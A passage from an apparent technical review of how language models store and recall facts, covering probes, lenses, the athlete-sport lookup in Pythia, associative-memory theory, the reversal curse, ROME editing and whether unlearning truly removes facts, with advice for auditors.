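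The other flaw is that some names evoke someone or something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the lens was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, probably because the law firm Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For Barry Sobel, another actor, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" evoked machining and manufacturing, since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

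These are individual cases, and the researchers did not measure how often such mix-ups occur. They still matter for audits, because a readout for a private person with a famous surname could return facts about someone else. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking which entity the model associates with each name, but they did not test either remedy.

### Recognising a relation and reading its object

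Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, asked which relations a linear probe can recognise. Their probe has to tell from the model's internal state whether the model is about to name, say, a constellation or a spouse, but not which constellation or spouse.

Researchers had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters fill in the blank subject and object of a sentence. Just before the object, they recorded what each attention head added to the hidden state. A probe trained on these additions, with five examples of each of five relations, identified the relation 91% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. When they kept only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the text, which agrees with the three-stage account of recall.

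Results varied widely across the 16 relations. In the same model, the F1 score was 0.99 for constellations but only 0.47 for mothers, 0.41 for spouses and 0.40 for "part of". The probe was less precise for relations with many possible objects. Wikidata, the public database used in the study, lists 88 constellations but more than 1.2 million children. Precision was also lower when several relations typically connect the same two entities, and higher when the example sentences for a relation used similar words. The probe also did better on relations for which it relied on fewer attention heads.

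Relations with many possible answers also tend to have poor LREs, as Hernandez and colleagues had suggested, and questions about parents are difficult for both the probe and the LRE. The probe recognises the constellation relation almost perfectly, but the LRE in OLMo-3-7B reproduces only 47% of the model's answers about it. A model can evidently have a very readable representation of the fact that a question is about constellations without representing each star's constellation that way. Popovič and Färber stress that their evidence is correlational and that they can't separate the possible causes.

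### Testing a readout on similar relations

Suppose an auditor fits a map on well-known capitals and applies it to a country whose capital the model refuses to name. The map might return the capital, the largest city or a foreign city with close ties to the country. High faithfulness on the original dataset doesn't rule out the largest city, because the capital is also the largest city in nine of the 18 countries that appear under both relations. The auditor needs test cases in which the similar relation has a different answer. For a map that is supposed to read where people live, the test cases would be people who were born in one city, work in another and live in a third.

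Successful edits don't show that a direction is specific to capitals either, because the causality score measures only whether the capital changed as intended. An edit that also changed the country's currency and language would count as a success. To rule this out, the auditor would have to test the edited model on those other relations too.

The bias needs a separate test because, on its own, the bias for sports gave the right answer for six of the 24 athletes. For an athlete the model knows little about, the map could return a common sport. The link Lu and colleagues found between linear relations and fabrication in models' own answers also held for a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model (correlation 0.58). An auditor can apply the bias alone, or apply the map to the states of invented subjects, and check whether the supposed secret still appears.

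A map can also look accurate because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Valer and colleagues propose a collapse score to detect this:

collapse = 1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the permitted answers for one subject, and H is its entropy, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all answers equally likely). If a model answers "yes" with certainty for half the subjects and "no" with certainty for the other half, the score is 0. If it gives "yes" a probability of 90% for every subject, the score is 1, and a map with a suitable bias and a matrix of zeros would reproduce its answers perfectly. For Gemma-2's judgements of whether a sentence states an opinion, the score was 0.91.

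If a readout passes these tests, the auditor has grounds to say that the model's state identifies Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Otherwise, the auditor has shown only that the model associates Warsaw with Poland, which could be true even of a model that has lost the fact.

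## The non-linear lookup of an athlete's sport

A linear map can read "basketball" from the hidden state at the end of "Michael Jordan" only if earlier layers have put that information there. The model receives the name as two tokens, and neither alone is enough to identify the sport, because many people share the first name or the surname. The layers that look up the sport have to combine the two tokens, which a linear function can't always do.

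### Why a linear function of the names can fail

Suppose a model has to learn the sports of four athletes:

| | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | basketball | baseball |
| Tim | baseball | basketball |

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are real basketball players, and the other two entries are assumed for the example. Each first name and each surname occurs once with each sport, so neither name alone indicates the sport. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or".

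Let m, t, j and d be the vectors for Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan, and represent each athlete by the sum of two of them. A linear readout computes a score f(x) = w · x + c, which should be positive for basketball and negative for baseball. But whatever w and c are,

f(m + j) + f(t + d) = w · (m + j + t + d) + 2c = f(m + d) + f(t + j)

The left side adds the scores of the two basketball players, so it should be positive, while the right side adds those of the two baseball players and should be negative. Since the two sides are equal, no linear readout can meet both conditions, however long the vectors are.

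One non-linear step solves the problem. Suppose a neuron adds 1 if the first name is Michael and 1 if the surname is Jordan, then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three. If a second neuron does the same for Tim Duncan, the sum of the two outputs is 1 for both basketball players and 0 for both baseball players. A linear readout of the neurons' outputs can therefore identify the sport, which a linear readout of the names could not do.

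Real names are usually easier. An athlete with a unique surname causes no conflict, since the surname's own vector could contain the sport.

### Five layers that find the sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such a lookup neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of five blog posts. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their dataset had 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

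The researchers switched off parts of the model to find out which ones were needed to recall an athlete's sport. For two-token names, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position, where the state becomes roughly a sum of one vector per token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn that sum into a state from which a linear map can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers then move the sport to the end of the prompt, as in the three-stage account of recall. At the surname's position, the researchers could remove MLP 1 and all attention from layer 2 onwards with little effect.

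The five MLPs left to explain take the sum of two name vectors as input and output three numbers, one for each sport. Nanda and colleagues computed these numbers by projecting the state after layer 6 onto the three directions that an attention head in layer 16 converts into higher scores for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The highest number gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. Since the directions came from the model's weights and not from a trained probe, this is good evidence that the model itself uses a linear representation of the sport.

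### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The five MLPs contain about 50,000 neurons. The simplest hypothesis, called single-step detokenization, is that individual neurons work like the Michael-and-Jordan neuron above. To save space, each neuron would respond to many names, and each name would activate its own combination of neurons. Together, those neurons would add everything the model knows about the athlete in one step. The Google DeepMind team tested several predictions of this hypothesis in the third post, and most of the evidence went against it.

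If the lookup took one step, the five MLPs would work in parallel. The researchers tested this by cutting the connection between pairs of MLPs, replacing the output that one passes to the other with that output's average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2, so later MLPs seem to build on the results of earlier ones. This evidence is not conclusive, because MLP 2 might only rescale the name vectors in a way that later MLPs rely on.

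The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons supply every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could output, disabled one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year of his Olympic appearance, possibly because both answers are years.

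The most intricate test asked where in the model the two names are combined. For a neuron with average activation E, the researchers defined

non-linear excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither name)

A neuron that adds the two names' contributions has an excess of 0. One that outputs 1 only when both names are present has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that outputs 1 when either is present has an excess of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The team examined the neurons that most directly affect the attention head in layer 16. Typically, about 23% of a neuron's excess came from its own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so most of the combining happened in earlier neurons. The researchers had to make many subjective choices in this experiment and advise against relying on it too heavily.

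The other hypothesis was "hash and lookup". The difficulty in the four-athlete example is that the vector for Michael Jordan overlaps with those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The first MLPs might scramble each full name into a code nearly perpendicular to every other name's, even when the names share a token. A single neuron could then respond to every basketball player and to nobody else. Scrambling requires no knowledge of athletes, and even an untrained MLP should do it fairly well, so only the later MLPs would need to store facts.

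The evidence that the early layers only scramble the names was mixed. If an MLP preserved the additive structure of the names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs were 60 to 70% of the way from that to having no additive structure, and they broke it up more than randomly initialised layers did. But the accuracy of a probe for the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step at layer 5, whereas pure scrambling would have left it at chance in the early layers. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as MLP 1, so even the first layers depend on what the model has learned.

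The researchers found one neuron in layer 5 with an obvious connection to the task. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, this neuron is more active for the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers, but when the researchers removed that signal from its input, it was still more active for the baseball player 83% of the time. It isn't a pure baseball detector, since in Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

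The researchers also removed from each athlete's state everything that a combination of the other athletes' states could account for. The baseball neuron still did better than chance on the remainder, at about 60% instead of 50%. But if each state is a shared baseball direction plus a lot of noise, this procedure leaves some of the shared direction behind, which would produce the same result. For this reason, the researchers no longer treat the result as evidence for lookup, although it first seemed to show that the neuron detected individual athletes.

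The team rejected the strong form of both hypotheses. A weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the scrambling layers already contain some information about the sport, fits the results but is so flexible that they found it very hard to falsify. They largely gave up after six or seven person-months.

### Why the neurons may have no simpler explanation

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argue that pure memorisation offers little to interpret. A network that classifies images can use general features such as edges, and researchers can look for neurons that detect them. No such features connect names with sports teams. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's team.

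The remaining option is to describe each neuron as a table with one number for every athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network adds up thousands of these tables, and training adjusts them until the right sport has the highest total. This description is exact, but it amounts to listing the network's inputs and outputs. The team also trained small networks on random pairs, which were no easier to interpret even though the team knew all the data.

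The argument applies less well to tasks where rules of thumb help. Looking up an athlete's sport is partly such a task, because a surname alone gives some information about the sport, and a name's cultural origin may too. The failure with Pythia could also be due to limited data. With 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, the data were too limited to rule out many explanations.

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to treat the early MLPs as a lookup table and to study the states it produces. Researchers already treat the vectors for single tokens as a table whose entries may have interesting structure, even though the lookup itself doesn't. By analogy, Nanda and colleagues call the state at the end of a name a multi-token embedding. They extrapolate this advice from one kind of fact and expect that recall in several steps may work differently. In a later comment on the series, Nanda called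 the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to pursue other approaches to interpretability.

### Weights as an associative memory

Theorists have approached the same question from the other side, by working out how a network could store facts efficiently. One long-standing model is the associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of keys k and values v:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Here vkᵀ is the matrix that sends any vector x to v multiplied by k · x. The whole matrix therefore gives

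Wx = v₁(k₁ · x) + v₂(k₂ · x) + …

which is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to x. Suppose there are two keys of length 1, with k₁ · k₂ = 0.6. The input k₁ then returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. If the values are perpendicular and of equal length, v₁ still has the higher score, so the memory gives the right answer despite some interference.

Perpendicular keys would avoid interference, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that random keys and values allow far more. A d-by-d matrix can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to d², its number of entries, as long as each key has a different value. MLPs also have a capacity roughly proportional to their number of parameters. (All these results ignore logarithmic factors.)

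Nichani and colleagues then considered a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. It can answer every question correctly if either its attention layer or its MLP has roughly as many parameters as there are facts. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect facts to be stored in one rather than the other. They also proved that, in a simplified version of the model, training passes through a stage in which the answer depends only on the relation. For example, when asked for a country's capital, the model names a plausible capital before it has learned which one belongs to that country.

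The four athletes show why such a memory needs a non-linear step when the keys are sums of name vectors. Let the four name vectors be perpendicular and of length 1. The key for Michael Jordan then has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with Michael Duncan, 1 with Tim Jordan and 0 with Tim Duncan. If the memory stores +1 for basketball and −1 for baseball, the result for Michael Jordan is

2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0

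and the result for the other three is also 0. Squaring the similarities first gives 4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2 for Michael Jordan and 1 + 1 − 4 − 0 = −2 for Michael Duncan. The signs are now right for all four athletes.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build MLPs that work almost exactly like this, without training. (A Hebbian memory is an associative memory of the kind above.) They multiply the input by two random matrices, then multiply the two results number by number, which approximates the squared similarity. This resembles the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, because the first step is random and the final matrix stores all the facts.

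For evenly spread keys, the number of parameters needed to store F facts is proportional to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum. The best version of the construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. Garcia and colleagues also proved that one can rewrite any MLP exactly as a memory of this kind. But the rewriting works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so it doesn't identify the facts a trained MLP has learned. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), their shorter account of the research, lists extracting knowledge directly from the MLPs of pretrained models as an open problem.

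Keeping facts in one place takes some effort, even in small models. In earlier experiments, described in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer an MLP that already contained the facts it needed. They removed the connections that bypass the MLP and fixed some of the attention matrices to make sure that the transformer read the facts from the MLP instead of memorising them elsewhere.

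### Facts stored in the subject's vector

In Nichani and colleagues' theory, the subjects' vectors are random and fixed, so the weights have to store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues compared this case with one in which the model can also learn the subjects' vectors. Their one-layer transformers learned random answers for 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations.

With trainable vectors, 128 numbers per subject were enough for perfect recall in every configuration. With frozen random vectors, models with 16 relations needed 512. As the number of subjects increased, the required length grew logarithmically for trainable vectors but roughly linearly for frozen vectors with a fixed-width MLP. In the matching theoretical construction, making the vectors trainable moves the facts from the MLP to the table of subject vectors, while the total number of parameters stays similar.

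A linear readout recovered every relation's answer almost perfectly from a subject's vector when the vectors were trainable and long enough. With frozen vectors, it performed at chance, even in models that recalled every fact. A failed readout at the subject can therefore mean that the model stores the fact elsewhere.

To find out what the MLP was doing, Ravfogel and colleagues froze trained models and assigned a new random answer to each pair of subject and relation. They then used the fitted readouts to calculate a new vector for each subject that encoded its new answers. Without further training, the models gave many of the new answers correctly, which they would have failed to do if the MLP had stored the old facts. The same procedure gave near-chance results in models trained with frozen vectors. So when subject vectors are trainable, the MLP learns to select the attribute that matches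 the relation from the several encoded in the vector.

Models with this arrangement also tend to confuse one attribute of a subject with another. With 16 relations and only 48 numbers per subject, the model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its wrong answers were other attributes of the same subject. In a model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy, 39% of wrong answers were of this kind.

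### How the two accounts fit together in pretrained models

In a pretrained model, the two accounts probably describe successive steps. A name like "Michael Jordan" has no entry in the table of token vectors, so the model has to build a vector for it. The early MLPs can do this by acting as an associative memory that maps the combined name to a sum of attributes. Later layers then select from that sum. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the structure they found may arise in the middle layers for multi-token names.

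Their probes of five pretrained models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, are consistent with this. For attributes of people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.44 at the original token vectors and 0.69 at the best layer. In a separate dataset, on facts the models could recall, the probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time, while always giving the most common answer was right 14 to 18% of the time.

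The accounts do conflict for subjects with a single token, such as "Poland", whose vector could contain the capital before the first layer. A late MLP that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" might store the capitals or only select them, depending on the account. Probes alone can't show which account is right, and Ravfogel and colleagues ran the freezing test only in their small models.

### Recall in the reverse direction

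If a model looks up facts by subject, a fact may be hard to retrieve from its object. Suppose a memory contains the single pair W = vkᵀ, where k stands for Tom Cruise and v for his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The input k returns v. The input v returns v multiplied by k · v, which is close to zero if the two vectors are unrelated, and never returns k. Retrieving the son from the mother requires a second entry, kvᵀ.

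*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in trained models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each. Given a description, the largest model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first, but never if it had put the name first. In the latter case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in recall from the weights.

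GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because the training data are unknown and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

The gap between direct and reverse recall is much smaller in newer models. Of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues considered encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from nine percentage points to two. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse in the reverse direction, and nine did better. The models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

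Changes to training can also help models recall facts in reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing its fine-tuning data. But a model that answers in both directions may still have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, so that they sometimes had to predict the subject from the object. On facts about invented celebrities, this gave 45% accuracy in reverse for Gemma-3 4B and 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero when the subject was never hidden during training.

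Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for an offset vector that leads from a fact to its reverse. With the training method they used for Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish offsets that lead to a fact's reverse from offsets that lead to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the two directions are separate entries, although a non-linear connection remains possible. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that even in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order, an edit to a fact can work for one direction of questioning and have no effect on the other.

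### Knowing which subject to enter

An auditor can read a fact from the model's state after the lookup much more easily than from the weights. Even for three sports in a small model, the lookup involved five layers and tens of thousands of neurons, and no known method lists the names that such layers respond to. Reading the state takes one run of the model on the name, plus a readout fitted on known facts of the same relation.

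But the model looks up only the names that the auditor enters. To test whether a model has memorised a particular person's address, an auditor can enter that person's name. Finding out whose addresses it has memorised requires a list of candidates, and anyone missing from the list goes unchecked. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own advice has a similar limit, because someone who doesn't understand how the MLPs work will find it hard to verify that they have found all the facts the MLPs add.

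Prompting with only the object can miss facts that the model would give when prompted with the subject. If the training text always gave the person before the address, prompting with the address may reveal nothing, even though the model would give the address when prompted with the person's name. The auditor should therefore test both directions where possible. The multiple-choice results suggest also giving the model candidate names, since it may pick out one that it wouldn't produce unprompted.

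## Several contributions to one answer, and where to delete a fact

After the early layers look up a subject's attributes, later layers turn one of them into the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that several kinds of component add to the right answer's score, and that most of them would give a wrong answer on their own. Trying to delete a fact by blocking one component's contribution may therefore change the answer while leaving the fact available to the others.

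### Dividing up a token's score

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a whole hidden state. Direct logit attribution applies it to the output of a single component, such as an attention head or an MLP. Suppose the components add the vectors c₁, c₂ and so on at the final position, and u is the row of the unembedding for "Italy". Leaving normalisation aside, the score of "Italy" is then

u · (c₁ + c₂ + …) = u · c₁ + u · c₂ + …

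Each term is the direct contribution of one component. An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from. Chughtai and colleagues used this to split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the words that express the relation.

The method measures direct effects only. If a head mainly changes what a later MLP does, the MLP gets the credit.

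### Four kinds of contribution

The researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, the same model as in the athlete lookup. They wrote 106 prompts on ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise attributes of the subject even if the prompt asks for something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
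- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many possible answers, such as the names of countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both. One of them adds 0.96 to the score of "Italy" from the tokens of "The Colosseum" and 0.30 from "is in the country of".
- MLPs raise many possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one.

Over the whole dataset, the MLPs supplied 30% of the right answer's score, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the score.

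To check that the outputs of relation heads do not depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five strongest heads between prompts about different subjects. The swap did not reduce performance on average for sports, but it slightly reduced the correct answer's lead for countries.

They also cut the direct path from each kind of component to the output. For countries, this raised the model's loss on the right answer by 207% (MLPs) to 710% (relation heads). But the results varied by relation, and removing the subject heads raised the loss for sports by only 17%.

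The boundary between the types of head is somewhat arbitrary, and the dataset is small and limited to simple categories. The same types appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but they were less distinct in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. In that model, a relation head raised the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers stopped those words from receiving information from the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport, so earlier heads had evidently copied the sport to those words.

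### Why the right answer wins in the sum

The following scores for "The Colosseum is in the country of" are invented:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The subject heads alone would rank "Rome" first, and either the relation heads or the MLPs alone would rank "Spain" first. Only the mixed heads rank "Italy" first, by half a point. "Italy" leads the total by 2.5 because it is the only candidate that fits both the subject and the relation. If these were the only three tokens, the softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 51% from the mixed heads alone and 88% from the total. Removing the subject heads would leave "Italy" and "Spain" tied at 5, while removing the relation heads and MLPs would leave "Italy" and "Rome" tied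 at 4.5.

Wrong answers from both groups appear near the top of Pythia's actual ranking. "Italy" comes first, followed by "Albania", which fits the relation, and "Rome", which fits the subject.

The relation heads and MLPs contribute much the same scores for every subject, as an offset vector does, so the information that links the Colosseum to Italy has to come through the subject and mixed heads.

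### How this differs from a single vector or map

Every transformer's scores are sums of contributions from its components, whatever those components compute. Chughtai and colleagues add that the contributions differ in kind and overlap on the right answer. An offset vector or a linear relational embedding (LRE) requires much more than scores that are sums, because a single vector or affine map has to describe the whole step from subject to object.

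The right answer can get the highest total score even when no such vector or map exists. If an attention head always gives the subject the same weight, its contribution is Ms, a fixed matrix M times the subject's state s, which is linear in s. But one of Pythia's subject heads attends strongly to basketball players and less to other athletes. Its weight a(s) depends on the subject, so its contribution, a(s)Ms, is not linear in s.

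Conversely, an accurate LRE doesn't show that the model uses a single route, because the LRE approximates all the later layers at once. Its bias term resembles the relation heads, which add nearly the same vector for every subject, and its matrix term resembles the subject heads, whose output depends on the subject. This fits the experiment in which Rohweder and colleagues swapped matrices between relations, though they used a different model and did not look at individual heads.

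### Rank-one editing

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), developed by Meng and colleagues, relies on the idea that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. ROME alters one MLP in the layers that causal tracing marks as important. It treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as an associative memory that maps a key k to an output v. The key is the vector that reaches W at the subject's last token, for example at the end of "Autonomous University of Madrid". ROME then searches for a v that makes the model give a chosen new answer, such as "Sweden" instead of "Spain".

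The last step is to add a matrix Δ to W so that, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) puts it in its summary of the method, (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The simplest choice is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For the input k, this update adds v − Wk to the old output Wk, which gives v. As in any associative memory, the outputs for similar inputs change too, so ROME also uses statistics on other subjects' keys to limit side effects.

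Each edit covers one fact in one direction, and Meng and colleagues note that the reverse statement needs a second edit.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where such edits work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time, and computed

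rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If "Sweden" rises from 2% to 90%, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.9.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within layers 4 to 9 still worked for those facts.

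These figures need careful reading because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested other measures and editing methods. The variant most relevant to unlearning lowered the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Tracing was no more useful in that variant, adding at most 0.3 percentage points to the variation explained for any of four editing methods. The largest gain in any variant was 3.2 points, in a test designed to resemble causal tracing.

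Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added. In the table's invented scores, subtracting 3 from "Italy" in any one of the four rows lowers its total to 4.5, so "Spain" has the highest total. The other three rows still contribute as much to "Italy" as before.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component stored the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) showed this for truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and Veitch optimised edits to 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which they chose because probes could detect truthfulness there. These edits worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to those heads, but so did many optimised edits to 16 random heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads chosen at random.

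### Edits aimed at the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem lies with the kind of tracing. Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output, which may favour components that extract a fact over those that look it up. They instead selected the MLPs that perform the lookup. For athletes, these were the MLPs in the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rises sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

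They then fine-tuned only the selected components, with the same number of parameters for the lookup, tracing and random selections. In one experiment, they trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still chose basketball:

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
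| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After attribution patching, the model never gave the answer in the original format but usually recognised it in a list. Training the lookup MLPs mostly avoided this. However, a score of 11% when choosing among four sports is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid the word "basketball" and had not simply lost the facts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was about 60% for every method.

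Changing the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes is a better test, because the forgotten answers differ. After these edits, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten facts returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes trained on unedited athletes recovered the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits, and least well after the lookup edits.

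Training the lookup MLPs has a large advantage over tracing, but its advantage over training without localisation is less certain. In the relearning test, training all components or a random selection was competitive with training the lookup MLPs. Some of these baselines were also competitive in the probe test on Gemma-2-9B. On CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, the lookup edits did better on multiple-choice questions, but no more than 7% of the facts returned under any method, so the relearning test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

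The results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the answer. Guo and colleagues tested whether the change survives a new format or further training. They too found that output-based tracing was often no better than updating the whole model.

### Facts stored in known weights

In ordinary models, nobody knows exactly which weights hold a fact, so researchers have begun to choose which weights will store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so that training on a group's details updated only those weights.

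They then ran three unlearning methods and checked whether these changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a weight assigned to the forget set gets a higher score for change than one outside it, so 0.5 means no targeting. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, while an "oracle" given the true locations scored 0.915.

The researchers next fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them up to 200 times per person. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to select model components, leaked many of the forgotten email addresses. The oracle leaked the fewest. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, it was no more resistant than SimNPO, which doesn't localise facts. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not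 come only from being given the location.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from its own experiment with known locations. A score for locating stored facts was almost perfect, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale, but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. Updating a separate set of small added matrices gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

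The best weights to change also depended on the unlearning objective. When Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of weights for two similar objectives, only about 14% of the weights in each set were also in the other. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) conclude from controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that locating the parameters associated with some knowledge does not ensure its effective removal. Knowing the location can make deletion more robust, as in *LACUNA*, but it doesn't determine which weights to update.

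### What a readout of one route can rule out

If a readout of one route doesn't find a fact, the fact may still be present in another. Suppose a developer edits an MLP in layer 17 so that the model no longer names Italy. For the same text, the edit cannot change any hidden state before layer 17. If an auditor could read "Italy" from the state at "Colosseum" after layer 10 before the edit, the same readout will still work afterward. A readout after layer 17 may find nothing, so an auditor who tried only that one could wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

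An auditor should also check more than one position and more than one head. In the larger Pythia, an athlete's sport is present both at the name and at the words "plays the sport of". If one subject head no longer raises the logit of "basketball", another subject head or a mixed head may still raise it. The auditor should concentrate on contributions that differ between subjects, since a relation head that raises every country doesn't show whether the model knows where the Colosseum is.

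Switching off all the known routes gives stronger evidence than reading them, because the auditor can see whether the model still recalls the fact. This test can also mislead, since other components often compensate when researchers remove one. A head may have contributed to the answer even if the model still gives that answer without it. For this reason, Chughtai and colleagues cut only the direct paths to the output.

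## Reading facts that the model does not state

If an attribute is already readable at the end of the subject's name, an auditor might be able to read it even when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues tried this on GPT-J with the maps they had fitted for each relation. Later researchers trained classifiers to look for facts that a model almost never states, but a fact found this way might come from the classifier's training rather than from the model.

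### The attribute lens

A linear relational embedding (LRE) estimates the model's output state from the hidden state at the subject. The attribute lens applies the same map to any hidden state h, followed by the unembedding D:

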